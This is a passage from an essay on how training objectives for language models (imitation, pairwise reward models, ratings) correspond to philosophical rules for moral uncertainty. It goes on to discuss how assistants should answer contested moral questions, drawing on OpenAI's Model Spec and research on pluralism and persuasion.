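Trading works best when there are several decisions to make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is a much better use of the money. On the common-sense theory, killing one is much worse, and helping homeless people is a slightly better use of the money.

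Suppose a slight difference counts as 1 and a large one as 10 on each theory's own scale. If the representatives bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and an even lottery on each decision gives each side an expected total of 5.5. If they bargain over both decisions together, each side gives way on the decision that matters less to it. Jenny then lets the two people die and funds the work on extinction risk, which is worth 10 to each side. When the decisions are taken separately, the second marketplace version permits any combination, including killing one person and funding the homeless, which is worth only 1 on each theory.

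Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Grouping all the decisions of a lifetime together would solve it in theory, but nobody could work out the answer, and any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. Newberry and Ord see the same dilemma for their parliament and settle for using common sense to decide when to convene it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose instead that an agent's options are all the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters together, so she should, but she can't decide on a plan for the rest of her life. This seems right for Jenny, though it implies that two people with the same credences and facing the same choices may have to act differently because one is better at planning.

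Timing matters in the same way. In Gustafsson's case of the reader awaiting a new paper, always going up is worse in expectation on both theories than always going down. Representatives who bargain after the paper arrives have only two options and can't agree, so the reader follows the theory that the paper favours and goes up. If they bargain beforehand, they agree on always going down, which is worth 4 on each theory, because the fallback lottery is worth only 3.7. Bargaining can avoid Gustafsson's problem, but only if the reader sticks to the contract after the paper changes their mind, and Gustafsson objects to such plans.

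### Voting when theories only rank options

All the bargaining formulas require a measure of how much better one option is than another on each theory, which some theories don't provide. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading of Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. For such theories, they treat the problem as an election in which each theory's ranking is a ballot weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. They count the ballots by the Borda rule, which reward models also approximate when raters disagree.

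An option's score on a theory is the number of options that the theory ranks below it, minus the number ranked above it. When there are no ties, counting only the options below gives the same order. For the quarry, with 40% credence in Singer's view and 60% in Kagan's, the count is:

| Option | Options below it, Singer | Options below it, Kagan | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 1 | 3 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 |
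| Block neither | 2 | 2 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Block Shaft B | 3 | 1 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking Shaft A wins, as it does under My Favourite Theory. The compromise can't win outright here at any credence, and with an even split the first three options tie at 2. MacAskill and colleagues argue that preferring the compromise out of caution in such a tie would be a form of risk aversion, and that someone who is risk-neutral under MEC should be risk-neutral here too. They would not use Borda at the quarry in any case, because both theories there specify how large the gaps between options are, which Borda ignores.

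The rule does favour compromise when an option has broad support. In another of their cases, a judge called Julia must choose whether to convict a man she believes innocent, order a retrial, or acquit him, which would set off a deadly riot. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks convict first, retrial second and acquit third; 34% in one that ranks retrial first, acquit second and convict third; and 31% in one that ranks acquit first, retrial second and convict third. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict. Under the Borda rule, the retrial scores 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. She is certain that a retrial is at least second best, which seems a good reason to order one.

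A retrial also beats both alternatives head to head, so any rule that picks the Condorcet winner would select it. MacAskill and colleagues reject those rules because becoming more confident in a theory can make the outcome worse by that theory's own standard. In their example, a military commander has four plans and five theories. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a typical Condorcet rule switches from the plan that theory ranks second to the one it ranks third. Under Borda, the same change moves her from the plan the theory ranks last to the one it ranks second.

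Borda has a related weakness, which is that adding or removing an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose a manager choosing among three job candidates has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. C wins with a credence-weighted Borda score of 1.1, ahead of A with 1.0 and B with 0.9. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40, even though B came last when A was included. MacAskill and colleagues aren't sure how serious this is. In real elections it encourages tactical voting, but a moral theory can't misreport its ranking, and an agent who misreported it would deceive only herself.

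## Which training objective behaves like which rule for moral uncertainty

Suppose a developer trains a model to advise rescuers at the flooding quarry. The raters all know the facts, but 40% of them hold Singer's view and 60% hold Kagan's. The developer might ask for each rater's first choice, for comparisons between pairs of options, or for a rating of every option. The model's advice depends on which of these the developer collects and how the model is trained on them.

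| Training | Model's advice | Rule with the same result | When they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate first choices with log loss | Block Shaft B 40% of the time, Shaft A 60% | Lottery weighted by credence | If the model fits the data |
| Imitate first choices, then always give the likeliest answer | Block Shaft A | My Favourite Option | On each prompt separately |
| Fit a reward model to comparisons, then optimise strongly | Block Shaft A | Borda rule | If raters choose consistently and see all pairs equally often |
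| Fit scores to ratings by least squares, then optimise strongly | Block neither | Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) | If all raters use one scale |
| Maximise the score of the worse-off view | Block Shaft A | None | Never |

The table is a theoretical derivation that applies results from earlier sections to the scores that Kaczmarek and colleagues give for the quarry. It assumes that the prompt comes up many times with no clue about who labelled it, that each option has a single wording, and that the model can represent any set of probabilities. "Strong" optimisation means that β is so small that even a slight lead in reward makes the model almost certain to choose the leading option.

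In the closest published work, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) went in the opposite direction, starting from the philosophers' rules and building learning agents to follow them. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning implements MEC if the reward is the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores.

If we treat the share of raters who hold a view as the credence in that view, the first four matches are mathematically exact whenever the conditions in the last column hold. But the justification for the rules does not carry over. MEC is meant for someone who thinks Kagan's view is 60% likely to be true, and a view isn't 60% likely to be true just because 60% of raters hold it.

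### Working through the table

Singer's supporters all write "block Shaft B" and Kagan's all write "block Shaft A", so log loss is lowest when the model gives those answers 40% and 60% of the time. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the same lottery as the starting point for bargaining, but imitation has no bargaining step. Both sides rank blocking neither shaft second, so that answer never appears in the data, and no change of loss function or temperature will recover it.

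With comparisons, Shaft A wins 60% of its contests against Shaft B, 60% against blocking neither and all of them against partly blocking both. Its average is 73%, compared with 67% for neither and 60% for Shaft B. By the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model ranks the options in that order. The fitted lead of Shaft A over neither is only 0.27, but a model that starts with equal probabilities will recommend Shaft A 93% of the time at β = 0.1. Nash learning also chooses Shaft A, because it beats every alternative head to head. (Despite the name, this has little to do with Nash's bargaining formula, which at the quarry mostly blocks neither shaft.)

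With ratings, the fitted scores are the averages, which are exactly the options' expected choiceworthiness: 10 for blocking Shaft A, 11 for Shaft B, 11.2 for blocking neither and 0 for partly blocking both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimal policy for averaged rewards, which is the usual one with the average in place of a single reward. If the starting model recommends every option equally often, then at β = 1 the trained model still mixes, recommending blocking neither 47% of the time, Shaft B 39% and Shaft A 14%. At β = 0.1, blocking neither rises to 88%. Unlike MEC's choice, the result also depends on what the model recommended before training. If it starts out recommending Shaft B half the time and blocking neither only 1% of the time, then at β = 0.1 it still recommends Shaft B 87% of the time after training,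 and blocking neither overtakes Shaft B only when β falls below about 0.05.

The last row follows the approach of Chakraborty and colleagues, who train for whichever group is least satisfied. The lower of the two views' scores is 10 for Shaft A, 8 for neither and 5 for Shaft B, so Shaft A wins. Group size has no effect, so the result would be the same if only one rater in a hundred held Kagan's view. This makes the objective unlike any rule that uses credences.

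The worst-off objective also depends on a number that comparisons can't reveal. Adding 10 to every score on Kagan's view leaves his supporters' choices unchanged and raises every option's average by 6, so "neither" still has the highest average. But each option's lower score is now 10 for Shaft A, 15 for Shaft B and 16 for "neither", so the worst-off objective switches to "neither". Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that weighted averages are the only way of combining the groups' rewards that never changes its choice because of such shifts. Multiplying the rewards also fails, unless one first subtracts each side's fallback score, as Nash's bargaining formula does.

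Developers can also choose a rule between the average and the worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes combining several reward models by taking their mean, taking their minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose a developer applied the third method to two reward models, one for each view, weighted 40/60. The variance between the views is 0 for Shaft A, 15.4 for neither and 54 for Shaft B, so Shaft A wins with any multiplier above 0.08. This would be MEC with a penalty for options that the views score differently. But the method was designed to guard against errors in reward models, and an option isn't mistaken just because two moral views value it differently.

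### How hesitant raters bring comparisons closer to MEC

So far every rater has chosen the option they score higher, every time. Real people waver when two options seem close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each rater their own Bradley–Terry curve, so that a rater who scores two options u(a) and u(b) prefers a with probability

σ( k [u(a) − u(b)] ),

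where k measures how decisive the rater is. (They call it β.) When k is small, the curve is nearly straight, and an option's share of wins rises almost in proportion to its average score. The comparisons then carry some information about strength of preference, which perfectly consistent choices would hide.

In the quarry case, this changes the winner. If every rater's k is below about 0.7, the reward model scores "neither" highest, as MEC does. Above that, it scores Shaft A highest, as Borda does. At k = 0.7, Kagan's supporters choose Shaft A over "neither" 80% of the time, so ordinary hesitation would be enough to move a pairwise reward model from the Borda result to the MEC result.

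Decisive raters reveal less. Gölz and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can do with one comparison per rater. With each rater's scores between 0 and 1, there are cases where the best achievable average score exceeds the method's average by a factor of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k).

That is 1.08 at k = 1, when a rater picks the best possible response over the worst 73% of the time, and 2.5 at k = 5, when they do so 99% of the time.

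The match with MEC also requires both groups to be equally decisive. If Kagan's supporters were twice as decisive for the same difference in score, training would treat their scores as twice as large, and with very hesitant raters, "Shaft A" and "neither" would tie. So the reward model does have an exchange rate between the two views, but it depends on how decisive each side's supporters are, and it is hard to think of a moral reason for using that rate.

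### What happens when developers rescale the ratings

Ratings have a more obvious version of this problem, since one rater's 8 may be another's 5. A developer could rescale each rater's scores so that all raters have the same spread. This is in effect the variance normalisation that MacAskill and colleagues propose for incomparable theories. In the quarry example, it again produces a tie between Shaft A and neither.

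Ecoffet and Lehman show how fragile the method can be. They trained agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems. In one, the agent can let a trolley hit X people or divert it onto one bystander. Diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X under a utilitarian theory, while under a rule-based theory they score −1 and 0. They then added a "doomsday" action that harms a large number of people and scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the rule-based one. This action is never the best choice under either theory, but adding it changed many of the agents' decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

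The doomsday action widens the spread of the utilitarian scores, so rescaling makes the difference between harming one person and harming several much smaller. Suppose X is 10 and we rescale within that single choice. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if it has more than 50% credence in utilitarianism. With it, the threshold rises to 77%. One atrocious response in a set of ratings could have the same effect, by reducing the influence of the raters who mark it most harshly.

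Ecoffet and Lehman rescaled each theory's scores over all the situations an agent meets, rather than within each choice. Their agents therefore still responded to the stakes, diverting the trolley at lower credences in utilitarianism as the number of people in its path (X) grew. Developers could likewise rescale each rater's scores over the whole dataset, so that someone who cares a great deal about euthanasia and little about speed limits would have more influence on euthanasia. Raters who care little about anything would still get as much total influence as everyone else.

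The researchers also tried giving each theory an equal budget of votes. In a one-off choice, each theory put all its votes on the option it ranked highest, so the theory with more credence won whatever the stakes, and a compromise that no theory ranked first almost never won.

### Which objective produces a compromise

At the quarry, ratings lead to the compromise and comparisons lead to one side's favourite. It would be a mistake to conclude that this is what the two kinds of training generally do. Shirali and colleagues give an example with the opposite pattern, in which three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths:

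| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average, so MEC allows either and rules out medium ones. But medium summaries have a slightly higher Borda count, so training on comparisons favours a length that no type strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues found something similar in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. Based on scores estimated for Republicans, Democrats and people who lean to neither party, the third of the four answers had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third preference of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average. A modest change in how often each answer served as an opponent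 changed the Borda winner.

Whether an objective blends views depends on the available options and how each view scores them. MEC picks a middle option when both views score it nearly as high as their top choices, and an extreme option when both score the middle one low.

### Averaging answers and averaging evaluations

"Averaging the raters' views" can describe two different calculations. Suppose the quarry model outputs the percentage of bricks to put in Shaft A. Kagan's supporters answer 100 and Singer's supporters answer 0. A model trained on these answers with squared error outputs their mean, 60. This partly blocks both shafts, which is the option both views rank last.

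Squared error here averages the answers:

a = Σ c(T) × a(T),

where a(T) is the best answer on theory T and c(T) is the theory's share of raters. MEC leaves the answers alone and averages their scores, Σ c(T) × CW(a, T), before choosing. If every theory prefers some other available option to a, that option has a higher average as well, so MEC can never choose a. Averaging the answers offers no such protection, because the calculation never asks how good the average answer would be.

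The two calculations do agree in one important case. If each theory's score falls with the squared distance from its ideal answer, and equally steeply for all theories, the expected score is

−Σ c(T) × [a − a(T)]²,

which is highest at the average of the ideals. That might be roughly true of a tax rate, where being slightly off costs little and being far off costs a lot. If one theory's scores fall more steeply, its ideal should count for more in the average. The quarry breaks the condition completely, as both views give high scores at the two ends and zero in between.

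Averaging conflicting answers is a danger mainly when the output is a number, such as a prison sentence or a share of a budget. This is because a language model trained on written answers learns to give each answer some of the time.

### What a single repeated answer reveals

A model that always gives the same answer may still be hedging carefully between theories, because MEC commits to one option whenever that option scores best. Researchers often treat this lack of variety as a sign that the model ignores minority views. In the quarry example, the model trained on ratings has zero entropy because it gives only one answer, but that answer reflects both views. The imitating model has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and each of its answers is one side's favourite and a bad result for the other.

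A model's commitment to one view may also reflect no rule for moral uncertainty. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the winner among equally rewarded answers may just be the one the starting model was most likely to give.

A model that always gives its most likely answer doesn't follow My Favourite Theory either. Suppose 40% of raters hold a view based on rights, 30% are total utilitarians and 30% are average utilitarians. Asked whether to kill one person to save ten, both kinds of utilitarian say yes, so yes wins with 60%. Asked how to spend a bequest, the total utilitarians want more happy people to exist, the average utilitarians want existing people to be happier, and the raters who believe in rights want to respect the donor's wishes, which wins with 40%. The model would override rights on the first prompt and uphold them on the second,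 while a follower of My Favourite Theory would uphold them on both. The model is following My Favourite Option, applied one prompt at a time. Gustafsson stresses the weakness of this rule, which is that a series of such choices can be cyclic.

Generalisation can blur the difference. When Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural value, the models also took that side on topics they had never trained on. A reward model trained on data where the same side wins on most prompts may learn to favour that side everywhere, and its behaviour would then look much more like My Favourite Theory. To implement My Favourite Theory deliberately, a developer would have to find the largest group of raters and train only on its labels. The developer would also have to decide how finely to divide the groups, just as philosophers must decide whether two versions of utilitarianism count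 as one theory.

### Why the share of raters is not a credence

Every match in the table replaces the credences in the philosophers' rules with shares of raters. Some researchers make this substitution explicitly. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing an agent's credences on the designer's beliefs or on a survey of stakeholders, although the two methods could give very different numbers. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use the proportion of people who endorse a theory as a proxy for credence, so an evenly split population gives each of two theories a credence of 0.5.

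To convert the share of raters who favor an answer into a credence, you need to know how reliable the raters are and how independently they judge. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, you start with no opinion, and each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right. If yes leads by d votes, the odds that yes is right are 1.5^d. The share is 60% in both a 6–4 vote and a 60–40 vote, but the first should leave you 69% confident and the second 99.97% confident. If raters do no better than chance, neither vote is evidence for either answer. If they are right only 40% of the time, the 60–40 vote is strong evidence for no. And if all hundred raters formed their opinion by reading the same newspaper, their votes together are little more evidence than a single vote.

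This formula is the same as the one for strong optimisation. If the model starts at even odds, training on a 60/40 split gives it odds of 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.05, those are the odds that a 20-vote lead among independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, would justify, but developers don't choose β based on how much independent evidence they have.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* makes a related distinction. When raters provide evidence about an objective fact, it may be defensible to replace a split vote with the majority's verdict. When they provide evidence about a community's standards, the split is what the developer wants to learn, so training should preserve it. When they have authority to decide how the system behaves, the 60% have a claim to influence, and how much they should get is a question of fairness. The 60% figure does not directly give the probability that Kagan is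 right about canaries on any of these readings.

The figure may not describe the population. In Chakraborty and colleagues' analysis, each group's weight in a single reward model is its share of the feedback, so raters who give more feedback count for more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that when the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy optimises an implicit combination of their judgements rather than society's preferences.

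Szabo and Modgil accept shares as a starting point but argue for adjusting them to the circumstances. In their example, a small robot in a burning hospital can save either one patient or a stock of insulin that many people will need if a military blockade continues. The robot lacks the computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will continue, so they give utilitarianism less weight when evaluating the choice to save the insulin, but not the choice to save the patient.

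When the theories' weights vary between options, an option can score higher on every theory and still lose. For example, an option that scores 10 and 2 with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 averages 2.8, while a rival that scores 9 and 1 with equal weights averages 5. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a fault. It would be simpler to leave the credences alone and lower the utilitarian score for the insulin, because the robot is unsure how long a blockade will last, and a utilitarian score can already reflect that kind of factual uncertainty.

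### When raters reward balanced answers

The answers so far all recommend an action, but an assistant could also describe what Singer and Kagan believe and leave the choice to the rescuer. Raters judge this kind of survey like any other response. If they all prefer it to a bare recommendation, even one they agree with, strong optimisation on either comparisons or ratings will make the model give it every time. With comparisons, the survey can win even if few raters like it best, as long as most of the other raters rank it second.

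This result matches no rule for moral uncertainty, because the rescuer who reads the survey still has to decide which shaft to block. The ratings also now record what people want from an assistant, and someone who is certain that Singer is right may still want the assistant to explain both sides.

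## What an assistant should do when a question is contested

A student preparing for a classroom debate on euthanasia wants to understand the arguments. Someone who already knows them may ask an assistant for its own opinion. A third user, about to board a plane, tells an assistant with payment access to give £500 to "the best charity" before the tax year ends at midnight. This user needs the assistant to choose a charity and make the donation rather than give an even-handed comparison of animal charities and health charities.

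Philosophers devised their rules for moral uncertainty to guide people who have to act, like the rescuer at the quarry, so the rules apply most directly to the third request. They are little help in deciding what to tell the student, who doesn't need anyone to choose.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

How an assistant should respond also depends on whether the disagreement is moral or factual. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies its rule against taking a stance to moral questions. For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, it calls for models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.

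Many political questions involve both factual claims and value judgments. OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy mentions that higher taxes could pay for public services, that they might drive money abroad, and that some supporters consider them fairer. Economists can investigate the first two claims by studying what happened after governments changed tax rates, but data can't establish that rich people ought to pay a larger share.

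An assistant can commit to an answer on one part of a question and report competing views on another. How often doctors break the rules in countries that allow euthanasia is a factual matter. If good figures exist, the assistant should give them plainly, even if they are embarrassing for one side. Presenting them as one side's opinion would be false balance, because readers would think the evidence weaker than it is. Whether people have a right to choose when they die is a question of values, so the assistant can report the competing views.

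Some factual questions have no settled answer. Suppose nine studies predict that a tax rise would bring in £2–4 billion a year, and one predicts that it would lose money. "Probably £2–4 billion, with a small chance of a loss" is a more useful answer than "Economists disagree about whether it would raise money", which is true but misleading. The first answer tells the user roughly how likely each outcome is. It also fits the current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty as part of honesty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

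It is harder to say which moral questions are closed. OpenAI wants its models to state clearly that slavery is wrong, but in the early 1800s many people disputed this. An assistant told then to stay neutral on disputed moral questions would have given Harman's slaveholder a balanced survey of opinion on whether to beat the people he enslaved. OpenAI concedes that its principle may be controversial because the assistant may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

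The slaveholder example also counts against committing to one view. When the prevailing view is wrong, an assistant that adopts it does even worse than a neutral one. A committed assistant that had learned from the slaveholder's own society might well have told him the beatings were his duty, while a neutral survey of views would at least have included the abolitionists.

### Three kinds of pluralism

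Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect a range of views.

**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, an Overton-pluralistic model M satisfies

M(x) = W(x).

A single response can meet this standard by giving every reasonable answer, as a good survey of the euthanasia debate would. A model fails if it omits a reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model which gives only one of several reasonable answers may have picked it in an idiosyncratic or biased way. They also suggest that training on human preferences may already push models towards covering more views, to the extent that users like such answers.

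**Steerable pluralism** means faithfully taking a particular perspective when directed to, such as arguing an assigned side in a debate or adapting to a culture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation, in which the model follows an individual user's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the idea to organisations and stresses that a model should adopt an organisation's policy, not just imitate its decisions. In one of the domains it studied, models were about equally accurate on the final decisions, but their reasoning matched the organisation's to very different degrees. A model that reaches the right decisions in ordinary cases through the wrong reasoning may fail in unusual ones.

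**Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in proportion to how common each view is in a particular population. This is useful for simulations such as piloting a survey, where a researcher wants a hundred simulated respondents to disagree about as much as a hundred real ones. Balanced essays from each respondent wouldn't show that disagreement.

One model can do all three, for example by surveying the debate for the student, arguing one side when a user asks, and simulating the public for the researcher. But a single prompt can call for incompatible answers under each approach, so the model has to work out which one the user needs. None of them helps much when an assistant must give £500 to charity for a user whose values it doesn't know. Listing the reasonable charities doesn't choose one, the user hasn't specified a perspective, and it would be odd to spend the user's money on a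 charity picked at random in proportion to public opinion.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's 2025 rules on contested questions start by banning the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising some viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI regards refusal as taking a side because it implicitly endorses the status quo. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence.

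In OpenAI's sample answers, an assistant asked whether it believes in affirmative action may say it has no opinion but can present different perspectives. If asked whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, it should say yes, and OpenAI marks down an answer that uses the question to reflect critically on American history. If a user asks whether misgendering one person would be acceptable to stop a nuclear war and allows only yes or no, the assistant should answer with just "yes".

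Users and developers can change this default. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should argue for taxes. If a developer tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, it should tell users flatly that it doesn't believe in affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. In ChatGPT, where people expect objectivity, OpenAI says the assistant must not let third-party customisation introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Users of another company's app have less protection and could easily mistake an opinion the developer asked for for the model's default.

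Under the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's rulebook, the model can still take a side when asked. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the rulebook.

"Taking a side when asked" can mean arguing for a side the user has chosen, which is like writing a speech for a debating club. It can also mean choosing the side, which is more contentious because the user may take the choice as advice.

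### Why an assistant might give a verdict

A verdict is easy to criticise. If an assistant says that euthanasia should be legal for terminally ill adults, journalists can report it, opponents can attack its reasons, and the developer will have to defend or change it. A survey of different views can be just as biased, through the order of its arguments or what it leaves out, but detecting that bias may take a large study. An assistant that commits to one view is also predictable, because everyone who asks gets the same answer.

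Committing may also be more honest. Suppose a model says it has no opinion on euthanasia, but answers yes 95 times in 100 when users insist on a yes or no. Users would want to know about that lean, whether or not a model can have opinions the way people do. The lean may be an accident of training, such as a slight preference in the starting model that reinforcement learning amplified. If so, the model should tell users how little its verdict is worth rather than deny having one.

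People also have sensible reasons to ask for a verdict. Someone with ten minutes to fill in a ballot may prefer a recommendation with two sentences of explanation, as a well-informed friend might give, to an essay.

A friend's opinion on a contested question reaches few people, and friends disagree with one another. An assistant that commits to one view gives the same opinion to everyone who asks, so it repeats any mistake to all of them. How much this matters depends partly on whether people change their minds in response.

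### How far chatbots move opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems whose task was to persuade competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

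The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speeds and message lengths, experts could match it after coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others that supports this, in which factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size. The evidence on personalisation is mixed, however. The same paper cites work by Matz and colleagues in which AI-written messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

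Hidden persuasion, where a chatbot slips its view into conversations about other topics, may be weaker because each exchange has less room for facts and arguments.

An assistant that gives its view when asked would probably change people's opinions less than the AI systems in these experiments did, because it isn't trying to win an argument and might give its verdict in two sentences. But a user who asked for its view may be more open to it than someone who came for help with something else.

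An assistant that commits to one answer pushes all its users the same way, whereas the effects of a chatbot that opposed whatever each user believed would partly cancel out across a population. Moving opinion among ten million users by one percentage point would be equivalent to 100,000 people changing sides, enough to decide a close referendum.

These results are a strong objection to an assistant that volunteers its opinions and argues for them at length. They are a weaker objection to one that gives a short verdict when asked, particularly if it explains the other side first. They also suggest that forbidding opinions isn't enough. If people are persuaded mainly by information, an assistant could give eight facts for legalising euthanasia and two against, say that the choice is the user's, and still shift many people's views.

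### Why describing the views is also a judgement

OpenAI's main argument for reporting is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 edition describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Reporting is clearly the best answer for the student preparing a debate, because an assistant that gave a verdict would be doing the part of the work that the student is supposed to learn.

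Reporting the arguments on each side can be a poor answer for someone with a decision to make. If a nurse asks whether to take a job at a clinic that provides euthanasia, a list of arguments for and against legalisation would be of little use. The assistant could instead explain that if a competent adult's consent is enough to justify ending their life, the nurse has no general moral reason to refuse, but if ending a life is wrong even with consent, the job would involve regularly taking part in that wrong. The assistant could then ask which view is closer to the nurse's own. This is still reporting, because the assistant hasn't said which view is right, but it doesn't evade the nurse's question.

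A more persistent problem is that somebody has to decide what goes into the description. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticised an earlier edition of the Model Spec for implying that an assistant could supply "important context" without entering the controversy. OpenAI's sample answers support the criticism. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the assistant in the approved answer says adoption can save a life and describes the advantages of a reputable breeder. In the rejected answer, it argues for adoption and mentions puppy mills. An animal-welfare campaigner could reasonably object that puppy mills are context a buyer needs, and that leaving them out favours the breeders.

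Giving each view space according to how many people accept it and how strong its evidence is doesn't fully settle how an assistant should answer a contested question. The two criteria can conflict, as when most people believe something that the evidence contradicts. On a question of values, there may be little evidence, which leaves acceptance. A view that 60% of people accept in one country may have 20% support in another, so the assistant has to choose which population to count.

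#### Asking each side whether the answer is fair

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that people on each side of a controversial question judge the assistant's answer. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on each side. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval".

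The proposal avoids some appealing but unworkable definitions. Stray argues that an AI trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would lie to stop them from changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough, because true facts alone can deceive people, and Stray considers "objectivity" too incoherent to be useful.

Suppose a developer tests three descriptions of the euthanasia debate:

| Description | Supporters who find it fair | Opponents who find it fair |
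|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 70% | 70% |
| Third | 85% | 75% |

Only the second description has equal approval from both sides, but more people on each side find the third fair. Requiring exact equality would select a description that both sides like less. It would be better to allow a small gap in approval, or to maximise approval on whichever side approves less, which selects the third.

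The test works best on disputes about values. If many people on one side believe something false, they will approve less of an accurate answer, and the developer could equalise approval only by softening the facts or by making the answer worse for the other side. The developer also has to decide what the sides are. A test with supporters and opponents of euthanasia would not reveal that an answer ignored the separate concerns of disability campaigners. Even so, asking people whether a description is fair to them is a better check than the developer's sense of balance, because people are good at noticing when someone has misdescribed their own position.

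### Giving different users different answers

Mixing protects against everyone making the same mistake. Suppose a question has a right answer, and the best available judgement is 60% likely to be correct. If the assistant commits, there is a 60% chance that every user gets the right answer and a 40% chance that none does. If it gives that answer to 60% of users and the opposite to the rest, the share who get the right answer is 60% or 40%. The average falls from 60% to 52%:

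0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A society might accept that loss to preserve both views, especially if people could later compare the results. Mixing also suits tasks where nobody relies on a single answer, such as suggesting essay topics or writing characters with different politics.

Advice chosen at random is hard to justify to the people who receive it. Two nurses with the same values might ask about the same job on the same day and get opposite recommendations, and neither would know that the assistant could just as easily have given the other answer. A lottery can be a fair way to allocate something scarce, such as the only dose of a drug, but every user can have a balanced answer. If enough people read it and reach their own conclusions, the population will keep its variety of views without the assistant choosing at random.

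If an assistant chooses at random, it should at least tell the user, as in OpenAI's example of the imaginary coin. A user who knows that the answer was random will give it little weight.

Matching answers to users is different from drawing lots, even when both give the same totals. If the assistant works out from past conversations that 60 of its users favour euthanasia and 40 oppose it, and then agrees with each of them, its answers split 60/40, as they would if it drew lots in those proportions. But drawing lots would expose many users to the view they reject, whereas matching only repeats what they already believe. Giving a Catholic perspective when a user asks for one is ordinary steerability. Guessing that the user is Catholic and presenting the Catholic answer as the correct one is telling people what they want to hear, which the 2026 Model Spec forbids.

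### Acting when the user's view is unknown

When someone asks an assistant to act, the best guide is usually what that person wants, even if others would choose differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should follow a chain of command, an order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. So an assistant given £500 of someone's money to donate should first check whether the user has said anything about charities and, if there is time, ask the user, rather than start with which charity moral philosophy favours.

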